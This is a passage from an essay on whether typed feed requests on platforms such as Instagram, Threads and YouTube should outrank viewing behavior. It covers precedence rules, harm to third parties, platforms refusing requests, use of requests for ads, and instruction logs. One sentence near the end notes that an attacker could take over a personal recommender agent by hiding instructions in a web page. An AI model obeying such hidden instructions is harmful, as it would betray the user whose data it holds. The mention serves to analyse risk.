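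Solarova and colleagues also point out that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted the limits of their evidence, while other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. This could encourage auditors to choose checks that are easy to complete. But the researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may describe more thorough tests. The reports cover a period that ended in June 2024, before the typed requests on Threads, Facebook and YouTube existed.

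Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors simulate users and record how the recommender responds. For typed requests, auditors with access to the ranking system could also run the removal test on a sample of real feeds. They could report how many videos change on average when they remove the text and when they remove nothing.

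## Whether a request should take precedence over behavior

A removal test can measure how much of a feed a written request controls, but not how much it ought to control. If a user asks for fewer pranks and then watches every prank to the end, the platform has to choose which of the two to follow. The case for following the request can be put like this:

1. A written request expresses what the person wants after thinking about it.
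2. What a person wants after thinking has authority over what they do on impulse.
3. When the two conflict, the system should therefore follow the request.

In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) make a moral case of this kind for recommenders built on language models, which would work from a readable statement of the user's goals. They object that current recommenders depend on mass surveillance, concentrate power in a few companies, treat behavior as if it were preference, and weaken "attentional agency", the ability to direct one's attention deliberately and for reasons. The last two objections bear on whether a request should take precedence over behavior.

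Revealed preferences can differ from considered ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. People often act without these conditions. Someone who reads an infuriating post to the end may underestimate how much such posts harm them over time, have nothing better on the screen, or give in to an impulse.

### Objections to each step

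A request can fail the same three conditions. A person who types "no more pranks ever" in a temper shows little self-control, and few users know what else the platform offers. The first premise is therefore false as a general claim. But Lazar and colleagues want the system to discuss preferences with the user and keep the result where the user can inspect and correct it, rather than rely on a single typed sentence. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) describes similar software agents, called "Attention Guardians", which would learn people's values by talking with them. This reply works for requests that the user has had a chance to reconsider, but gives much less support to a request that someone typed once and forgot.

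The second premise seems to give a user's plans for the evening priority over what the user wants when the evening comes. Watching pranks after a hard day isn't necessarily a lapse, and a wish for documentaries may come from a sense of what educated people are supposed to watch. One answer is that a user writing a request can allow for tiredness, for instance by asking for pranks only on Fridays, while a user swiping to the next clip isn't deciding anything about the week.

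One reason to give a request precedence over behavior is that adults are entitled to decide how to spend their attention, even if they decide badly. Finishing a clip is also a decision, but it applies only to that clip, while the request applies to the whole feed. Users are also entitled to change their minds, so a request should take precedence only as long as the user can easily withdraw it.

Giving the request precedence raises the problem of paternalism, because the system withholds videos that the user would gladly watch right now. Paternalism usually means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their agreement, and here the user asked for the interference. But that defense covers only what the user asked for. If a system takes "more long history videos" as a sign that the user wants self-improvement and removes comedy as well, it is acting on an assumption about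 what is good for the user. Lazar and colleagues allow "value-aligned nudging" and limits that protect society. These may be justified, but on other grounds, because the user didn't request them.

### The case for following behavior

People tell feeds very little about what they want, and Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that only a small minority use the controls that feeds already offer. When Instagram extended its topic controls to the main feed, Social Media Today predicted that people wouldn't use them. Lena Slachmuijlder disputes this view in Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, partly because participants in the CTRL-Rec study liked typing requests. But those 19 people had agreed to spend eight minutes doing so, so the study can't show how many people would type requests in ordinary use.

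Even when a user types a request, most of the feed is left undecided. A request for "fewer pranks" doesn't help the system choose between two cooking videos, so the system has to use the user's behavior or guess. It therefore makes sense for a request to take precedence when it conflicts with behavior, but not to replace the viewing record.

Lazar and colleagues go further and argue that users or regulators could forbid the collection of behavioral data "without degrading ranking quality". The evidence doesn't support this yet. In the tests by Spotify and by Öncel and colleagues, text profiles predicted people's choices less well than behavior did. Lazar and colleagues reject the prediction of behavior as a standard, and the weaker predictions don't prove that text profiles made the feed worse. But Lazar and colleagues also cite the film recommender by Ramos and colleagues as evidence that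 text profiles perform about as well as conventional methods, and Mamie and van den Bergh's reproduction of that work casts doubt on this claim.

Following people's aspirations may also produce feeds that nobody watches. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says that a chronological feed can halve engagement and leaves users much less satisfied (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). A chronological feed reflects people's deliberate choices about whom to follow, so this looks like evidence against deliberate choice. The drop in satisfaction matters more than the drop in engagement, which could just mean that people stopped watching things they didn't value.

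But Mosseri was speaking while Australia consulted on forcing platforms to offer a chronological feed, a requirement Instagram has an interest in resisting. Unlike a chronological feed, a typed request also doesn't require giving up prediction. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users rated ranked tweets only slightly higher than recent ones. Mosseri's figures are a reason not to discard behavior, but they don't show whether a request or behavior should take precedence when the two conflict.

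### A mixed rule and three users

One compromise is to treat requests to exclude something as binding and weigh requests for more of something against predicted engagement. Lazar and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which some preferences are "near-absolute constraints" and others are much softer.

The reason for the division is that mistakes differ in cost. Let p be the probability that the user wants an item at that moment, b the benefit of showing it if they do, and h the harm of showing it if they don't. Showing the item is worthwhile when

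p × b > (1 − p) × h, or equivalently p > h / (b + h)

With invented values for b and h, the required probability varies enormously:

| Item | Benefit if wanted | Harm if unwanted | Show it if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scare story, after "nothing about illness" | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| Prank, after "fewer pranks" | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Documentary, after "more long history videos" | 5 | 1 | 17% |

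**The first user excludes a distressing subject.** Slachmuijlder cites a case from *Algorithms of Trauma*, a 2023 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, in which Facebook repeatedly showed distressing medical content to a person with health anxiety who had asked more than 100 times to see less of it. One case can't show how common the problem is, but it does show why behavior is a poor guide here. Anxious people may stop at exactly the posts that frighten them, and a ranking system can easily count the pause as interest. No viewing record is likely to establish with 95% certainty that this person wants more of this content. Even Meta's improved model of users' interests was right about only 63% of the videos it picked out.

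The exclusion should therefore take precedence over the user's behavior. The user hasn't asked Facebook to treat their anxiety, even if a therapist might think that avoiding the subject prolongs it. However, a filter on illness could hide a friend's post about a diagnosis. An optional list of what the filter has removed would let the user find such posts without lifting the exclusion.

**The second user wants to learn history but rarely watches it.** Suppose the feed includes three documentaries an evening, and the user watches one in five. That is about four a week, which may be all they hoped for, and the 20% watch rate is above the 17% in the table. But a system that goes by engagement might drop the subject because the user skips 80% of the documentaries.

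Showing ten documentaries an evening might lead the user to watch 14 a week if they kept watching at the same rate, but they would also skip 56 and might well stop using the app. Documentaries should therefore still compete with other recommendations, but a request for more should give them an advantage, such as a few reserved places. If the user skips every documentary for several weeks, the system should ask why. They may want shorter films, prefer the same films on Sunday mornings, or no longer be interested.

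The mixed rule is only a rule of thumb, because the wording of a request only roughly indicates how harmful a mistake would be. Someone who asks for every post about a nearby wildfire has made a positive request, but missing one could be disastrous, so the system should follow the request as strictly as it would an exclusion. If showing a wanted post has a benefit of 20 and showing an unwanted one has a harm of 1, the system should show any post with more than about a 5% chance of being wanted.

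**The third user asks only for angry partisan posts.** This user also watches them eagerly, so the request and the behavior agree, and a rule about precedence has nothing to settle. The formula approves the posts too, because it counts only the user's own benefit and harm. With a term e for harm to other people, the condition becomes

p × b > (1 − p) × h + e

Even if the user certainly wants a post (p = 1), showing it does more harm than good whenever e is larger than b.

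Some of the harm falls on the user, if they come to think worse of their opponents, as readers did in Milli and colleagues' experiment. The rest falls on people who never agreed to it: those the posts attack, those who later deal with an angrier neighbor, and readers of authors who have learned that anger attracts an audience. Lazar and colleagues point out that users can't express support for a healthy public debate with a single click. They can at least mention the subject in a typed request, but they can't consent on behalf of everyone else.

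On Threads, anyone can repost another user's request and apply it to their own feed. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, suggests that popular requests could change what whole groups of users see at the same time.

To refuse the request, the platform would have to decide which political anger is legitimate, and it might silence people protesting real abuse. A narrower response would be to show this user the posts, within the platform's ordinary rules, but ignore their engagement when ranking the same posts for other people. The user would keep control over their own feed without influencing everyone else's. This wouldn't protect the neighbor, and nobody seems to have tested how much it would reduce the spread of such posts.

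### Requests that a platform doesn't accept

The platform decides which requests a user can make, as well as how much weight they get. When Instagram brought its controls to the main feed in June 2026, Bell asked for "posts from people I follow" and received the error message "no results found". The controls let users choose topics such as "rescue dogs" and "parenting humor", but not people. The message was misleading, since the posts existed.

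There may be a technical reason. According to Meta, the system that suggests posts for Instagram's feed doesn't handle posts from followed accounts, which appear alongside its suggestions. A control built for one system wouldn't automatically affect the other. But Meta designed both systems and could connect them.

Mosseri wrote that following accounts used to be a meaningful way to shape the feed, but that it "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over. He explained that people had moved their personal moments to stories and private messages, and that a feed in which one friend in fifty posts something polished isn't interesting. He also said Instagram was working on letting users request people, moods and types of content. For now, the controls Meta lists include a chronological feed of followed accounts and a feed of favorites. Later that month, The Next Web's *Instagram wants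 to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reported that users were still asking for a chronological feed of people they follow.

A separate feed doesn't fulfill the request, because the user has to keep choosing it over the default. If Mosseri is right that engagement can halve without recommendations, Instagram also has a commercial reason to leave the default alone. That doesn't prove its motive is commercial, because he says satisfaction falls too. But a platform can follow every request it accepts and still give users little authority if it refuses the requests that would hurt its business most. Meta's delivery figures probably leave out refused requests, because the figures cover interests that the system has stored.

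Regulation could narrow this discretion. Slachmuijlder quotes a model bill from the Knight-Georgetown Institute that would require platforms to let users communicate their preferences "expressly and unambiguously", and to take "all reasonable steps" to make the feed consistent with them. This is close to a legal rule that requests take precedence over behavior, though courts would have to decide whether three documentaries in twenty videos are consistent with a request for more documentaries. She also describes a Dutch ruling that requires Meta to make feeds that don't use profiling easy to reach and to stop switching users back to profiled ones.

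Lazar and colleagues would rather take the decision away from platforms. They expect that if companies that profit from surveillance build the language-model recommenders, the same incentives will shape the new systems. They propose personal agents that gather posts from many sites on the user's behalf. Such an agent could accept a request for posts from friends, but it would need access to those posts, which large platforms may refuse. It would also hold a detailed model of its user, and an attacker could take control of the agent by hiding instructions in a web page.

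### Typed requests and advertising

Requests also give platforms information that advertisers would pay for. Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's interactions with its generative AI features to personalize content and ads in most regions. In announcing the change, Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, and ads for boots. Fortune (2025) reported that Christy Harris, a privacy manager at Meta, told reporters many people assumed the company was already doing this.

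Whether the change covers feed requests depends on what the policy counts as "AI at Meta". Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, explains that the term covers generative AI features across Meta's products, and that the data includes prompts, requested actions and feedback. This could easily describe a typed feed request. Meta calls Dear Algo "AI-powered", and Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) says that its topic controls use AI. But neither announcement describes the feature as part of AI at Meta or mentions ads.

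The answer may not matter much, because other categories in the policy seem to cover feed requests. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists the information Meta may use to personalize ads and other content. The list includes posts, and a Dear Algo request is a public post. It also includes "apps and features you use, and what actions you take in them", which would seem to cover typing a topic into Instagram's settings. Both categories remain in Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated in July. The policy therefore appears to permit Meta to use feed requests for advertising, but it doesn't establish that Meta does so. When Dear Algo launched, PPC Land noted that Meta hadn't specified whether requests contribute to ad targeting or long-term profiles.

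The uncertainty matters most for the first user, whose request for "nothing about illness" reveals a health worry. Meta promises not to choose ads using conversations with Meta AI about health, religion, politics and several other sensitive topics, but it is unclear whether a request typed into a feed control counts as a conversation. The request may not keep out ads for medical tests either, because Instagram's announcement covers recommendations and a separate system selects the ads.

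YouTube's help page doesn't address whether the prompt a user types for a custom feed influences ads. It describes the feed as private, meaning that other viewers can't find it, and explains that creators earn money from it as they do from Home.

If platforms use written requests to target ads, they treat instructions as data about the user. People who suspect this may censor what they type, especially on subjects where behavior is the worst guide to what they want. Lazar and colleagues argue that the more accurate a model of a user becomes, the more important it is that the user controls it. For written requests, that would mean platforms clearly promise to use the text only for the feed unless the user agrees otherwise.

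### A log of instructions

*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, October 2026), from a group based mainly at Columbia University, proposes giving users more control through a settings page that logs every instruction they have given, such as a request for more posts about PEPFAR, the American program against HIV and AIDS. Users could change old instructions, and "up" and "down" controls beside each one would let them correct a feed that had changed too much or too little. The proposal is partly a response to the problem that people who habitually engage with low-quality but addictive posts get more of them.

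The log would address several weaknesses of typed requests. The user could see and delete a forgotten request for videos about Lübeck. The first user could turn an exclusion up to its maximum, while the second could keep history at a modest level. The platform would no longer set a single request weight for everyone. It would still decide how much each press of "up" raises a weight, and an increase from 0.7 to 0.8 might change nothing on the screen.

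The only challenge Cheng and colleagues list for the log is building a feed algorithm that responds reliably to instructions. They don't list user effort, although they warn that few people would switch to alternative recommenders, another of their proposals, without clear benefits. A user with 20 instructions would have to set 20 strengths and would have 190 pairs of instructions that might interfere with each other, since more history leaves less room for everything else. In the *Compass* study, seven people with a simpler set of written preferences made only one change to them in ten days. Lazar and colleagues admit they have no easy solution to this problem and call for interfaces that balance user input with effortless viewing.

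In the same white paper, Cheng and colleagues also suggest a periodic summary that compares what people have engaged with to the goals they have set, with automatic adjustments to the feed when the two diverge. Combined with the log, the summary could reduce the work by showing only the instructions that conflict with recent behavior. Once a month, the second user might learn that they had skipped most of the documentaries and choose whether to keep, change or drop the request. Exclusions would stay in force without renewal. Automatic adjustments would save even more effort, but the platform would decide what counts as falling short of a goal, and users would have to read the log to find out what it had changed.
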